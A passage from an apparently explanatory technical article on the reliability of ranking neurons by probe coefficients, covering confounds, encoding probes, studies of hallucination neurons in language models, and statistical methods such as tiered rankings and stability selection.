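Suppose a probe detects dishonest answers, and dishonesty has a 0.8 correlation with answer length. Neuron A tracks length exactly and has no other connection to dishonesty. Neuron B's activation is the dishonesty label plus noise with the same variance as the label. The first two columns of numbers describe this dataset, and the last describes one in which length and dishonesty are unrelated.

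| Neuron | Scaled coefficient | Correlation with label | Coefficient without the confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (length) | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0 |
| B (dishonesty) | 0.37 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Neuron A ranks first by both conditional and marginal association. With 1,000 examples, the gap between the coefficients is about six standard errors, so nearly every fold and every new dataset with the same confound would give the same order. Collecting more data with this confound would only make the wrong ranking more stable.

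A study of molecules shows that stability tests reveal little about confounds. In *Molecules Meet Language*, Elabid, Brzoza and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer to compress molecules, written as strings of symbols in the SELFIES notation, into 256 numbers and reconstruct them. They then trained linear probes to predict chemical properties from the 256 numbers. To test stability, they refitted each probe on 100 bootstrap samples and compared the coefficient vectors with the one from the full training data. The median cosine similarity was close to 1 for nearly all properties.

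With about 635,000 training molecules and 256 features, such agreement is almost inevitable. The probe for the number of spiro atoms (single atoms that join two rings) had an R² of only 0.09. Even so, if the features are uncorrelated, the formula from the section on weak signal gives an expected cosine similarity of 0.996 between the coefficients fitted to two independent datasets of this size.

The probes also passed a test with shuffled labels, which reduced R² to about zero. But many properties were closely related to superficial statistics of the string. For example, the number of heavy atoms (all atoms except hydrogen) had a Spearman correlation of 0.98 with string length. The probes' coefficient vectors were also much more similar than random vectors would be to the coefficient vectors of probes for the string statistics. Elabid and colleagues therefore warn that bootstrap stability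 doesn't show that a direction is free of confounds.

They used regression to predict each property from four string statistics: length, the numbers of branch and ring symbols, and the variety of symbols. They then trained new probes to predict only what this regression left unexplained. The table gives R² before and after this step for their main model.

| Property | Original property | Unexplained part |
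|---|---|---|
| Heavy atoms | 0.98 | 0.66 |
| Molecular weight | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Rotatable bonds | 0.69 | 0.48 |
| Solubility in fat (cLogP) | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Share of saturated carbon atoms | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The confounds mattered most for properties related to size and least for the share of saturated carbon atoms. A simpler version of the model depended on them more, with R² for heavy atoms falling from 0.96 to 0.38. Larger molecules need longer strings, and the regression removes that shared part as well, so these drops don't prove that the original probes were wrong. The new probes' coefficients were still somewhat similar to those of the string statistics. They were also just as stable as the old ones, so bootstrap stability couldn't distinguish the probes before the correction from those after it.

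### How strong does a confound have to be?

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, varied the strength of a confound. They generated about 380,000 sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, and controlled how often two properties, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together. They tested how well probes and sparse autoencoders recovered each property from the activations of two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B.

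The probes' accuracy hardly changed until the correlation between the two properties reached about 0.5, then fell. The probes did better than the autoencoders up to a correlation of 0.9. A probe can separate correlated properties if the activations represent both clearly and the data contain enough examples in which they differ. In the dishonest-answers example, neuron B would get all the weight if it had no noise, even with a correlation of 0.8. But the sentences in this study came from a simple grammar with four labelled properties, so 0.5 is not a safe limit for natural text.

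The autoencoder units raise a different problem for rankings. Most units responded to only one property, but each property was spread over many units, and a probe's accuracy generally levelled off only at about ten units. The top unit is therefore only one of several that carry the property. Amplifying the unit that best indicates a property can also change other properties. Mueller and colleagues amplified the unit most correlated with each property and measured the effect on all the properties in the model's final layer. They divided the effect on the intended property by the sum of the effects on the others. Averaged over properties, this ratio was between 0.25 and 0.84 for the three types of autoencoder they report, so the unintended effects together typically outweighed the intended one. Even the best unit had a ratio above 1 in only two of the twelve combinations of autoencoder, language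 model and correlation. The average stayed below 1 even when the correlation in the training sentences was only 0.1.

### Predicting activations from labelled properties

If researchers have measured the confound, they can control for it by reversing the probe. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, use an encoding probe, which predicts the activations from several labelled properties at once. For one neuron and two properties, y and z, it is the regression

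xⱼ = cⱼ + aⱼy + bⱼz + eⱼ

where cⱼ is a constant and eⱼ is the part that the properties don't explain. The coefficient aⱼ shows how the neuron's activation changes with y when z stays the same. With y alone, this would be much like an activation pattern calculated from the true label.

In the example of the dishonest answers, y is dishonesty and z is length. Neuron A gets a coefficient of 0 for dishonesty and 1 for length, and neuron B gets 0.71 and 0, so ranking by the dishonesty coefficient aⱼ puts neuron B first. This model also handles suppressors, because a neuron that carries only background noise has a coefficient of zero for the label. The correlation of 0.8 between dishonesty and length makes the variance of these coefficients 2.8 times what it would be if the two were uncorrelated. If dishonest answers were always longer by the same amount, no regression could separate dishonesty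 from length.

Shen and colleagues measured how much a whole group of properties contributes to a layer, rather than ranking neurons. Their encoding probe removes the group from the regression and records how much the share of unexplained variance rises. In the speech model wav2vec2, an ordinary probe identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3% (both averaged over classes, at the best layer for each). But removing the speaker's identity from the encoding probe raised the unexplained variance less than removing the phonetic or acoustic properties did, which suggests that the model doesn't mainly represent speakers, despite the higher accuracy.

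After further training to identify speakers, the model's top layers encoded almost nothing except the speaker's identity. An ordinary probe could still recover speech sounds from them at well above baseline accuracy, although phonetic properties explained hardly any of the variance. A probe can therefore be highly accurate for a property that has very little influence on the activations as a whole.

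Their second test compared grammatical features with word features, because a probe for grammatical category may succeed just by recognising words, as the control tasks showed. In BERT and two versions of wav2vec2, removing the word features from the regression raised the unexplained variance more than removing the grammatical features did. But removing the grammatical features still raised it when the word features were left in, so the activations contained grammatical information that the word features couldn't account for.

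The size of each contribution depends on how researchers represent the properties. Shen and colleagues caution that groups with more or richer features can appear more important, so comparisons between groups are only approximate. The method is also observational, so it can't show whether the network uses what it encodes. Above all, it can control only for recorded properties. If the regression left out answer length, neuron A would get a coefficient of 0.80 for dishonesty and rank first again.

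## How have rankings of neurons in language models held up when tested?

Dalvi and colleagues tested their neuron ranking partly with the probe that had produced it. Later studies of language models used harder tests. They used the top neurons as input to other classifiers, checked whether different methods and samples produce similar lists, compared selected neurons with random ones, and changed the selected neurons inside the network.

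### Separating the ranking from the classifier

Antverg and Belinkov compared three rankings of the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT. They used nine languages, 13 grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, and layers 2, 7 and 12, for 156 combinations in all. The rankings work as follows:

- Linear sorts neurons by the coefficients of a linear probe, much as Dalvi and colleagues did.
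- Gaussian models the activations in each class as a normal distribution. It builds its list one neuron at a time, always adding the neuron that most improves this classifier.
- Probeless needs no classifier. It adds up the absolute differences between a neuron's mean activations for the different labels. With two labels, this is simply the difference of class means.

Antverg and Belinkov gave the top k neurons of each ranking to both the linear and the Gaussian classifier. They also tested the reverse of each ranking and a random ranking.

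In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order, and the random order beat every reversed ranking. In the rest, the choice of classifier often mattered more than the ranking. In some of these, the Gaussian classifier did better with random or even bottom-ranked neurons than the linear classifier did with its own top-ranked neurons, and in others the linear classifier had the same advantage over the Gaussian.

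This is possible because accuracy depends both on how much information the neurons carry and on how well the classifier extracts it. When many neurons carry some of the information, a strong classifier can do well even with a poor ranking. The Gaussian classifier also had lower selectivity (the margin over a control task with random labels), which suggests that some of its accuracy came from memorising words rather than from grammar. Memorising helps most with parts of speech, where classes such as pronouns have few members. But the Gaussian classifier failed where few informative neurons had normally distributed activations, and its accuracy sometimes fell below that of always guessing the most common label.

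Comparing the rankings requires using the same classifier for each. The linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own for small sets of neurons, but better with its own for larger sets. A coefficient measures what a neuron adds to all the others in the layer, so the neurons with the largest coefficients aren't necessarily the best ones for a probe that uses only ten.

### Encoded and used information

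A layer encodes a property if a probe can recover it from the activations. The network uses that information if changing it changes the network's output. Antverg and Belinkov tested use with an intervention on English, Spanish and French text:

1. Run a sentence through the model up to the chosen layer.
2. Pick a new value for the attribute, such as past instead of present tense. Shift each of the top k neurons by the difference between its mean activations for the new and the old value, multiplied by a factor of up to 8 that is larger for higher-ranked neurons.
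3. Let the remaining layers predict the word. The intervention succeeds if the word keeps its dictionary form but changes its attribute, as when "makes" becomes "made".

Success rose with the number of neurons and then levelled off. The table gives the success rate and the number of neurons at that point, averaged over the nine cases in the paper's main results (English tense, Spanish number and Spanish gender, in three layers each).

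| Ranking | Success rate | Neurons changed | Cases with the highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 32% | 79 | 4 of 9 |
| Gaussian | 25% | 96 | 0 of 9 |
| Probeless | 36% | 44 | 5 of 9 |

The Gaussian classifier was usually the more accurate of the two with few neurons, but its ranking was the worst at identifying neurons that change the output. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the information a model encodes and the information it uses only partly overlap, and that Probeless is best at finding the neurons the model uses.

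The second conclusion is less secure, because the intervention favours Probeless. It shifts each neuron by a multiple of the difference between its class means, and Probeless picks the neurons for which this difference is largest, so those neurons receive the largest shifts. This could also explain why Probeless caused more unintended errors than the other rankings. The Linear ranking may benefit too, since its top neurons usually overlapped most with those of Probeless. Linear and Probeless shared the lead in a second model, XLM-R.

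The type of intervention also made a large difference. In layer 2, shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender changed 49% of the predicted words, and 37% of all predictions changed in the intended way. Setting the same 50 neurons to zero changed only 1% of the words, and none as intended. In most combinations, the researchers could zero 200 to 400 neurons of a layer without affecting the output. So if zeroing neurons doesn't change the output, that is weak evidence that the network ignores them.

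### How far do different methods agree?

Nobody knows which neurons are correct for a concept, so Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, compared methods by how much they agreed with one another. They had found that accuracy was a poor way to evaluate the methods. In BERT, a classifier given 100 random neurons identified parts of speech with 92% accuracy, the same as one given the 30 neurons that Probeless ranked highest.

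They compared six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R. Three were linear probes with a lasso, ridge or elastic-net penalty. The others were Gaussian, Probeless and IoU, which measures how much the words that strongly activate a neuron overlap with the words that have the property. The table shows each method's average Jaccard index with the others for parts of speech in BERT, using the top 10, 30 and 50 neurons of layers 1, 6 and 12.

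| Method | Average Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Elastic net | 0.258 |
| Lasso | 0.240 |
| Ridge | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Gaussian | 0.086 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 |

The averages in the table are lower than the overlap of over 60% reported in the paper's abstract, partly because they include all the weak pairs. The abstract's figure describes only the best pairs, Probeless with elastic net (66%) and elastic net with lasso (64%). Ridge never shared more than 29% with another method. The scales may also differ, because the paper defines the pairwise figure by the neurons two lists have in common. If 66% is the share of each list that appears in the other, the corresponding Jaccard index is only 0.49.

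Elastic net and lasso are the same probe with slightly different penalties, so their agreement is unsurprising. The agreement between elastic net and Probeless is more informative, because one ranking comes from a probe and the other from class means. But both use the same words and labels, so an accidental pattern in the data, or a confound such as word frequency, could rank the same neurons highly in both. Fan and colleagues warn that a group of similar methods can dominate a consensus, and that a new method that finds different neurons would score badly even if it were right.

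Their results also varied by layer. They combined the rankings into a consensus list and measured how much each method's list overlapped with it. For lasso, the overlap fell from 0.55 in layer 6 of BERT to 0.40 in layer 12, and from 0.47 to 0.27 in XLM-R. The overlap for Probeless fell much less in BERT, from 0.55 to 0.52. In the last layer of RoBERTa and XLM-R, ridge overlapped with the consensus list more than lasso did.

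Fan and colleagues attribute this to strong correlations among last-layer neurons. The explanation fits the pattern, since lasso tends to keep only one neuron from a correlated group, but they inferred the correlations from how the methods behaved instead of measuring them.

### The claim about hallucination neurons

Several groups have since tested a more ambitious claim, that a tiny set of neurons is associated with hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied six models from the Mistral, Gemma and Llama families. They asked each model questions from the TriviaQA dataset, ten times each, and kept 1,000 that it always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly.

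The researchers measured how much each neuron contributed to its layer's output while the model produced the words of the answer. They then trained a lasso probe to recognise false answers from these contributions. The neurons with positive coefficients are the H-Neurons. They made up between 0.01 and 0.35 of every thousand neurons, with about 35 in Gemma 3 4B.

On new TriviaQA questions, probes using the H-Neurons were right 70% to 84% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56% to 68% for probes using the same number of random neurons. The advantage mostly carried over to other question sets, including biomedical questions. The exception was Llama 3.1 8B on questions about invented things, where the H-Neuron probe was right 43% of the time and the random-neuron probe 51%.

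These results are good evidence that a few neurons can predict false answers. They don't show that another sample of questions would lead to the same neurons, or that other neurons wouldn't predict false answers just as well.

### What the replication found

Cavus and colleagues repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 4B and MedGemma 4B, a medical version of the same model. Each has 34 layers of 10,240 neurons, which gives 348,160 features. They sampled 2,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ (biomedical questions) and NQ-Open (questions people typed into a search engine). They kept only the questions the model answered correctly in all ten attempts or in none, and fitted a separate lasso probe for each model on each dataset.

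| Dataset | Gemma: neurons selected | Gemma: AUROC | MedGemma: neurons selected | MedGemma: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 9 | 0.811 | 4 | 0.735 |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 7 | 0.955 |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 2 | 0.612 |

Detection therefore replicated, though poorly on NQ-Open. Cavus and colleagues report larger margins than the original ones on TriviaQA and BioASQ, but the margins aren't comparable because theirs is the AUROC minus 0.5, while the original is the difference in accuracy between H-Neurons and random neurons. Their Gemma probe had a balanced accuracy of 71% on TriviaQA, which is closer to the original measure. Gao and colleagues reported 77% for the same model on a different selection of answers.

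Cavus and colleagues then tested whether other neurons could have served in place of the selected ones. They counted how many selected neurons had a correlation above 0.7 in absolute value with some neuron outside the list, refitted the lasso on five bootstrap samples, and compared the lasso list with an equally long list from a ridge probe. The table shows the results for Gemma. The TriviaQA row comes from a separate run that selected ten neurons.

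| Dataset | Neurons with a close correlate | Average Jaccard index between bootstrap samples | Lasso neurons also on the ridge list |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 7 of 10 | 0.47 | 1 of 10 |
| BioASQ | 8 of 8 | 0.69 | 2 of 8 |
| NQ-Open | 4 of 4 | 0.45 | 0 of 4 |

Of the 22 neurons the lasso selected, 19 had a close correlate that it left out, so other neurons could probably have taken their place. The same count for randomly chosen neurons would make this figure easier to interpret. With 348,160 candidates, many neurons may have a close correlate, and the result would then reflect the network in general more than the selected neurons.

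If all bootstrap lists had the same length, a Jaccard index of 0.47 would mean that two lists of ten typically share six or seven neurons. If the features were uncorrelated and unrelated to the label, the index between two bootstrap samples would be below 0.01 for lists this short. The lasso was therefore finding a real pattern, but about a third of the neurons on the TriviaQA list depended on the sample.

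Dilution among correlated neurons could explain the low overlap with ridge. The disagreement doesn't tell us which list is better.

Cavus and colleagues conclude that the neurons predict hallucinations but aren't a unique location for them. Their evidence is limited because five bootstrap samples give only ten pairs of lists, and both models belong to one family. They call their warning thresholds, such as a Jaccard index below 0.7, "empirical guidelines" rather than principled limits. The link between accuracy and stability mentioned earlier rests on only three datasets, which the two measures would rank in the same order by chance one time in six.

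### How many neurons, and which ones?

The lists in these studies are short, but Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) got much longer ones in *Readable but Not Controllable*. They applied a lasso to neurons from a single layer in each of three medical models and Llama 3.1 8B, using about 21,000 answers to medical questions per model. The lasso kept between 1,619 and 3,806 of the layer's 11,008 or 14,336 neurons. The number of nonzero coefficients depends on the penalty and the amount of data, so neither a list of four neurons nor one of 3,806 shows how many carry the signal.

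Which neurons rank highest also depends on how researchers measure a neuron's activity. Vankadaru and colleagues ranked neurons by how well each one alone separated true from false answers, once using an activation value taken inside the neuron and once using the neuron's contribution to the layer's output. The AUROC of the resulting probes nearly always differed by less than 0.003, but the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model.

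Measuring one word later had a similar effect. The top 50 neurons at the end of the question and those at the first word of the answer had a Jaccard index of 0.03 or less in every model. Yet the overall pattern of activity among the top 500 neurons was very similar at the two positions, with a similarity score of 0.86 to 0.95 out of 1. Vankadaru and colleagues suggest that the model represents the same information through different neurons at different positions. If so, a list of important neurons describes only one position in the text, even if the list is stable across folds.

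### Selected neurons against random ones

If many neurons carry the signal, random neurons should do almost as well as selected ones once there are enough of them. *NeuroActiSep* tests this in versions of Mistral, Qwen and Llama with seven to eight billion parameters. It uses a marginal ranking, much like Probeless, that scores neurons by the difference between their mean activity before true and before false answers, weighted by how strongly each neuron affects the layer's output.

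The first comparison uses sets of several thousand neurons on the dataset that supplied the ranking. The table gives the AUROC on held-out examples.

| Neurons | Mistral | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Bottom-ranked | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |

The bottom-ranked neurons are almost useless, so the ranking clearly separates informative from uninformative neurons. Yet random neurons did slightly better than the top-ranked ones, most likely because the information in the top neurons overlaps more than in a random set. A ranking that scores each neuron separately can't account for this overlap.

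Selecting neurons by rank helped more with small sets. The researchers transferred the ranking to two other datasets and trained probes on the top 4 to 256 neurons. For comparison, they drew 250 random sets at each size, with the same number of neurons from each layer. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the average random set at every size in all three models, with the largest margins for the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, selection helped up to 64 neurons in Mistral and up to 128 in Llama, but never in Qwen.

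Vankadaru and colleagues found much the same in medical models. Selected neurons outperformed random ones mainly in sets of fewer than about 50, and random sets did about as well at around 300. A probe on 500 random neurons from the best layer had an AUROC within 0.007 of the best probe's in all four models. It also had a higher AUROC than a probe on the whole layer, probably because thousands of additional coefficients add noise.

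These comparisons show that a ranking is useful for choosing the inputs to a detector limited to ten, but someone who can use 500 could draw them at random from a suitable layer.

### Do the neurons carry over to other questions?

A probe trained on one dataset can work on another even when rankings made from the two datasets list different neurons, so successful transfer doesn't prove that the same neurons matter in both. In Gemma 3 4B, Cavus and colleagues found four neurons on both the TriviaQA and BioASQ lists, one on both the TriviaQA and NQ-Open lists, and none on both the BioASQ and NQ-Open lists. Yet the probe trained on NQ-Open reached an AUROC of 0.81 on BioASQ, and the one trained on BioASQ reached 0.65 on NQ-Open.

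Four shared neurons are far more than chance would produce if every neuron were equally likely to be selected. But some neurons vary more or take part in more tasks, and would appear on many lists for that reason alone. One neuron in layer 16 was on the lists for TriviaQA in Gemma and for BioASQ in both models. Cavus and colleagues treat it as a candidate for further tests and don't claim that it encodes hallucination.

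Transfer was much worse between different kinds of task. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained lasso probes on five models and six domains: general knowledge, law, finance, science, moral judgement and flaws in code. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains, with a drop in all five models. Transfer was best between law and science, with an AUROC of about 0.7.

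Some probes did worse than guessing. One trained on code had an AUROC of 0.21 on moral judgement, which means it usually scored correct answers as more likely to be hallucinations than wrong ones. Vaddi and Vaddi take the results as evidence that different domains involve different hallucination neurons.

A confound could produce the same pattern. In several of these tasks, the model chooses from a few fixed answers and may err mainly when it chooses a particular one. The probe could then learn to detect that answer instead of the error, and it would be wrong wherever that answer is usually correct. "Hallucination" here also covers any wrong answer, including misjudging the tone of a financial news item, so the label may mean different things in different domains.

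Vaddi and Vaddi also refitted each probe with five random seeds and found an average Jaccard index of 0.47 between the selected sets, which they consider a sign of genuine signal. But a lasso probe on continuous features normally has only one solution, so a seed can change the list only if it changes the data split or the software stops before reaching the solution. In the second case, the disagreement comes from the fitting procedure, and the index doesn't measure how the list would vary with new questions.

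### Does the network use the hallucination neurons?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the models use the H-Neurons by multiplying the neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3. As the factor rose, the models generally became more likely to accept false premises, follow misleading context, give up correct answers when challenged, and obey harmful requests. The increase wasn't steady in every model and test. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons promote a general tendency to comply, and that hallucination is one result of this tendency.

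Later experiments measured factual accuracy rather than compliance. Cavus and colleagues suppressed or doubled the activations of the selected neurons and did the same to random neurons from the same layers. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the paper's random-neuron baseline in the last column.

| Model and dataset | Unchanged | Selected neurons suppressed | Selected neurons doubled | Random neurons |
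|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| MedGemma, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Cavus and colleagues report a significant effect beyond the random baseline, but their significance test compares only the unchanged model with the model whose selected neurons were suppressed. In Gemma, suppressing the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, but the random baseline was also 1.4 points below the unchanged model. In MedGemma, the random baseline differed from the unchanged model by 1.8 points, twice the effect of suppressing the selected neurons and in the opposite direction. Showing that the selection matters would require a direct test of selected against random neurons.

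It is also puzzling that suppressing the neurons made the answers less accurate. If the neurons caused hallucinations, accuracy should have improved. One possible reason is that the replication kept neurons with coefficients of either sign, so some of them may be associated with correct answers.

Two other studies found no reliable effect on accuracy. Vaddi and Vaddi set the selected neurons to zero in three models, which changed the hallucination rate by only 0.2 percentage points, and tripling the neurons' activations had no larger effect. Vankadaru and colleagues steered selected and random neurons in 16 combinations of model and dataset and found no significant advantage for the selected neurons in any of them. Some of these tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed an effect, but the larger tests showed none either.

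The experiments on multilingual BERT give reason for caution here, because changing the same neurons in a different way had a much larger effect. Vankadaru and colleagues limit their conclusion to the steering methods they tried in a single layer. So far, there is much stronger evidence that these neurons predict hallucinations than that they control them.

### A stable list that the probe can do without

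A selection of neurons can be much more stable than the hallucination lists when the signal is strong and the penalty is carefully chosen. Blicharz and Grunwald (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, trained probes to tell human texts from those of six language models. The probes used 9,216 activations as features, 768 from each of BERT's 12 layers, and 7,500 texts per language model. Ridge probes on all the features reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.999.

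Blicharz and Grunwald then ran five-fold cross-validation three times with a lasso penalty. Each of the 15 probes selected roughly 60 to 85 neurons, and the average Jaccard index between the selections was 0.67 to 0.76. They describe this as at least 150 times the chance level of 0.003 to 0.005, which assumes independent random selections. Because the probes shared about 80% of their training texts, pure noise would give an index of about 0.17 for uncorrelated features. The observed agreement is about four times as high, so the selection reflects more than noise. Some of the stability comes from the design, since Blicharz and Grunwald chose the penalty and the sample size to maximise the lowest Jaccard index among the six language models.

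Even this stable selection wasn't necessary for detection, because the other 9,000 or so features contained almost all the information needed. Replacing the selected neurons with their average values lowered the ridge probe's accuracy by at most 0.11 percentage points for five of the six language models, and by 1.06 points for the sixth.

Blicharz and Grunwald also copied the selected neurons' activations from AI texts into human texts. This changed the probe's classification of 1% to 8% of the human texts, 10 to 16 times as often as copying activations from random neurons did. They call this a causal role, but the experiment changed only the probe's inputs and recorded only its output, so it can't show whether BERT itself uses these neurons.

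The lists also depended on which language model had written the texts. For each model, Blicharz and Grunwald collected the neurons that at least 80% of the probes had selected. The average Jaccard index between two models' sets was only 0.07, and three pairs of sets had no neurons in common. Yet probes restricted to neurons selected using texts from other model families still recognised texts from an unseen family with 76% to 94% accuracy.

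## What should be checked before a ranking is reported, and what can be reported if it fails?

Seven checks cover most of the ways a ranking can go wrong. They are best run in order, because the early ones take little effort and can make the later ones unnecessary. Cavus and colleagues ran several of them in their replication of the hallucination-neuron study. All the numerical limits are conventions, so researchers should choose them before seeing the results and report the measured values too.

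1. Compare the probe's held-out score with its scores on shuffled labels, keeping related examples in the same fold. This tests whether the whole ranking could be noise. By convention, the real score should beat at least 95% of the shuffled ones. If it doesn't, there is no ranking to report, only the finding that this probe found no signal in this amount of data.
2. Calculate the correlations between features and their variance inflation factors. These show which features could replace one another. Common limits are a correlation of 0.9 or a factor of 10. Features beyond the limit shouldn't be ranked against each other, but the researcher can treat them as one cluster and continue.
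3. Divide the gaps between coefficients by their standard errors, taken from bootstrap samples or from fold SDs corrected for overlap. This tests whether chance could have put one feature above the next. If a gap is smaller than about two standard errors, the order is open and the two features belong in the same tier.
4. Repeat the ranking on two halves of the data that share no examples or groups of related examples. This rules out agreement that comes only from overlapping training sets. If the halves agree no better than they do with shuffled labels, the ranking has failed. The shuffled baseline can be above zero, since near-copies tend to get large coefficients in both halves whatever the labels are. If the halves disagree only about close neighbours, clusters or tiers may be enough.
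5. Refit the probe with a different penalty that gives about the same held-out score. If the order changes, it depended on the penalty, and the researcher should report clusters or make the penalty part of the claim. An activation pattern can also help to spot features that only cancel noise.
6. Test the ranking on new data from another source, preferably one where likely confounds such as answer length don't accompany the label. If the ranking changes, the claim applies only to the original dataset.
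7. If the claim is that the network uses the features, change them inside the network and compare the effect with that of changing random features from the same layer. If there is no difference, the researcher can still say that the features predict the label.

Sparse-autoencoder units need another check at step 6, because the features themselves may not reappear when the autoencoder is retrained. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) compared learned features from runs with different random seeds. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its best match in another run was 0.237, against 0.214 for random features. Only 2.71% of the features had a match above 0.5. The paper recommends limiting claims about individual features to these reproducible features.

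### Ranking clusters by removing them

When features are too closely correlated to rank separately, researchers can rank clusters of features instead. They usually form the clusters from the correlations between features, without using the labels. One method is hierarchical clustering, which repeatedly merges the most similar groups until none are more similar than a chosen cutoff. Au, Herbinger and colleagues (2021), in *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot*, point out that researchers can also group features using knowledge of the data, for example when several columns encode the answer to one question.

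The importance of a cluster G is then

held-out R² with all features − held-out R² without G

where the researcher refits the probe after removing G and averages both scores over the folds. For a yes-or-no label, AUROC or the probe's loss can replace R².

Removing one feature at a time understates the importance of near-copies. *Feature Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2023) shows that in a linear model, removing feature j raises the expected squared error by wⱼ² times the part of the feature's variance that the other features can't explain. For a feature with unit standard deviation, this is wⱼ²/VIFⱼ. If two features are identical, removing either one leaves the error unchanged, however much the label depends on what they share. Verdinelli and Wasserman call this "correlation distortion" and suggest dividing the increase in error by the feature's unexplained variance. In a linear probe,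 however, this gives the squared coefficient, so the ranking is as unstable as one based on coefficient size.

Another popular method shuffles one feature's values across the examples and measures how much worse the predictions become, without refitting the model. For a linear regression without a penalty, Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that the squared error rises by 2wⱼ² on average for a feature with coefficient wⱼ and unit standard deviation. Shuffling therefore gives the same ranking as the coefficients and can't confirm it. In nonlinear models, shuffling also creates combinations of features that never occur together, such as pregnant men. When Hooker and Mentch gave two features a correlation of 0.9, shuffling ranked them above three others with the same true coefficients in random forests and neural networks.

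Adding up the scores of a cluster's individual features cannot replace removing the whole cluster. *Variable Importance in High-Dimensional Settings Requires Grouping* (2023) notes that a sum favours large groups, an average penalises groups in which only a few features matter, and a maximum uses the best feature to represent the whole group. *Grouped variable importance with random forests* (2014) found that the importance of a group of correlated features in a random forest was larger than the sum of the features' individual importances.

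The clusters shouldn't share features. In a simulation in *Bridging extrinsic and intrinsic variable importance* (2026), three groups that shared predictive features got identical scores, so the method couldn't separate their contributions. Even clusters with no features in common can carry the same information. One sign of this is that all the clusters' losses add up to much less than the probe's R².

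Removing a cluster measures its conditional association with the label. To measure its marginal association, one can train a probe on the cluster alone and compare it with a model that has no features. The *xplainfi* package supports both methods.

### Reporting tiers

A tier is a set of features whose order can't be determined from the data. For example, if features 1 and 2 can't be ordered but both are reliably above feature 3, one can still report {1, 2} above {3} (*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models*, 2026).

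Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, developed a procedure that gives every feature a range of possible ranks:

1. Test every pair of features to see whether one is significantly more important than the other.
2. Adjust the p-values for the number of tests, for example with Holm's method, so that the chance of even one false ordering is at most 5%.
3. For each feature, count the a features that are significantly above it and the b features that are significantly below it. With d features in total, its rank is between 1 + a and d − b.

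All the ranges are simultaneously correct with at least 95% probability. The reported top-k set includes every feature whose range reaches rank k or better. This set contains the true top k with at least 95% probability, but it may have more than k features.

Neuhof and Benjamini treat the trained model as fixed and consider only the choice of examples used to measure importance. Even that choice can change the ranking. With samples of 50 examples from a bike-rental dataset, the most common ranking appeared 69% of the time, and another with two features swapped appeared 29% of the time. For probe coefficients, the tests must also account for the choice of training data, so they should use bootstrap standard errors for the differences.

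The ranges don't always divide the features into tiers. Feature X may be indistinguishable from Y, and Y from Z, even though X is clearly above Z. A boundary between tiers is justified only where every feature above it is significantly ahead of every feature below it. Otherwise it's better to report the ranges, as *Finite-Sample Valid Rank Confidence Sets* (2025) proposes for rankings of institutions such as hospitals and universities.

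Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) describe a simpler rule for top-k sets, the inflated top-k, in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*. It always keeps the first k − 1 features, then adds every feature that is nearly tied for place k. If only two features are candidates for that place, it keeps both when their scores differ by less than ε/√2, where ε limits how far the whole list of scores moves when one example is removed. The sets before and after the removal then share at least k features. But removing one of 2,000 examples changes a probe very little, so this guarantee is much weaker than one about a new dataset.

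### Stability selection

Stability selection produces a set of features instead of an order. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, describe the method as follows:

1. Draw a random half of the examples without replacement.
2. Run a selection method on this half. With lasso, one can start from a strong penalty and weaken it until q features have entered the probe.
3. Repeat this about 100 times and calculate each feature's selection frequency.
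4. Keep the features whose frequency is at least π, a threshold usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann report that the results vary little within this range of thresholds. If there are p features and V is the number of irrelevant ones in the final set, the expected value of V is limited by

E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p)

With 4,000 neurons, q = 56 and a threshold of π = 0.9, the bound is 56²/(0.8 × 4,000) = 0.98, or about one false selection. Lowering the threshold to 0.6 raises the bound to 3.9.

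The bound is easiest to derive for the version with pairs of disjoint halves, which Shah and Samworth (2011) introduced in *Variable selection with error control*.

1. A feature with a selection frequency of at least π must be selected in both halves of at least 2π − 1 of the pairs. For π = 0.9, that is 80% of them.
2. Suppose an irrelevant feature has a chance of at most q/p of being selected in one half. The halves are independent, so its chance of being selected in both is at most (q/p)².
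3. By Markov's inequality, which limits how often a non-negative quantity can be far above its mean, the probability that this happens in at least 2π − 1 of the pairs is at most (q/p)²/(2π − 1).
4. Adding this up over at most p irrelevant features gives the bound.

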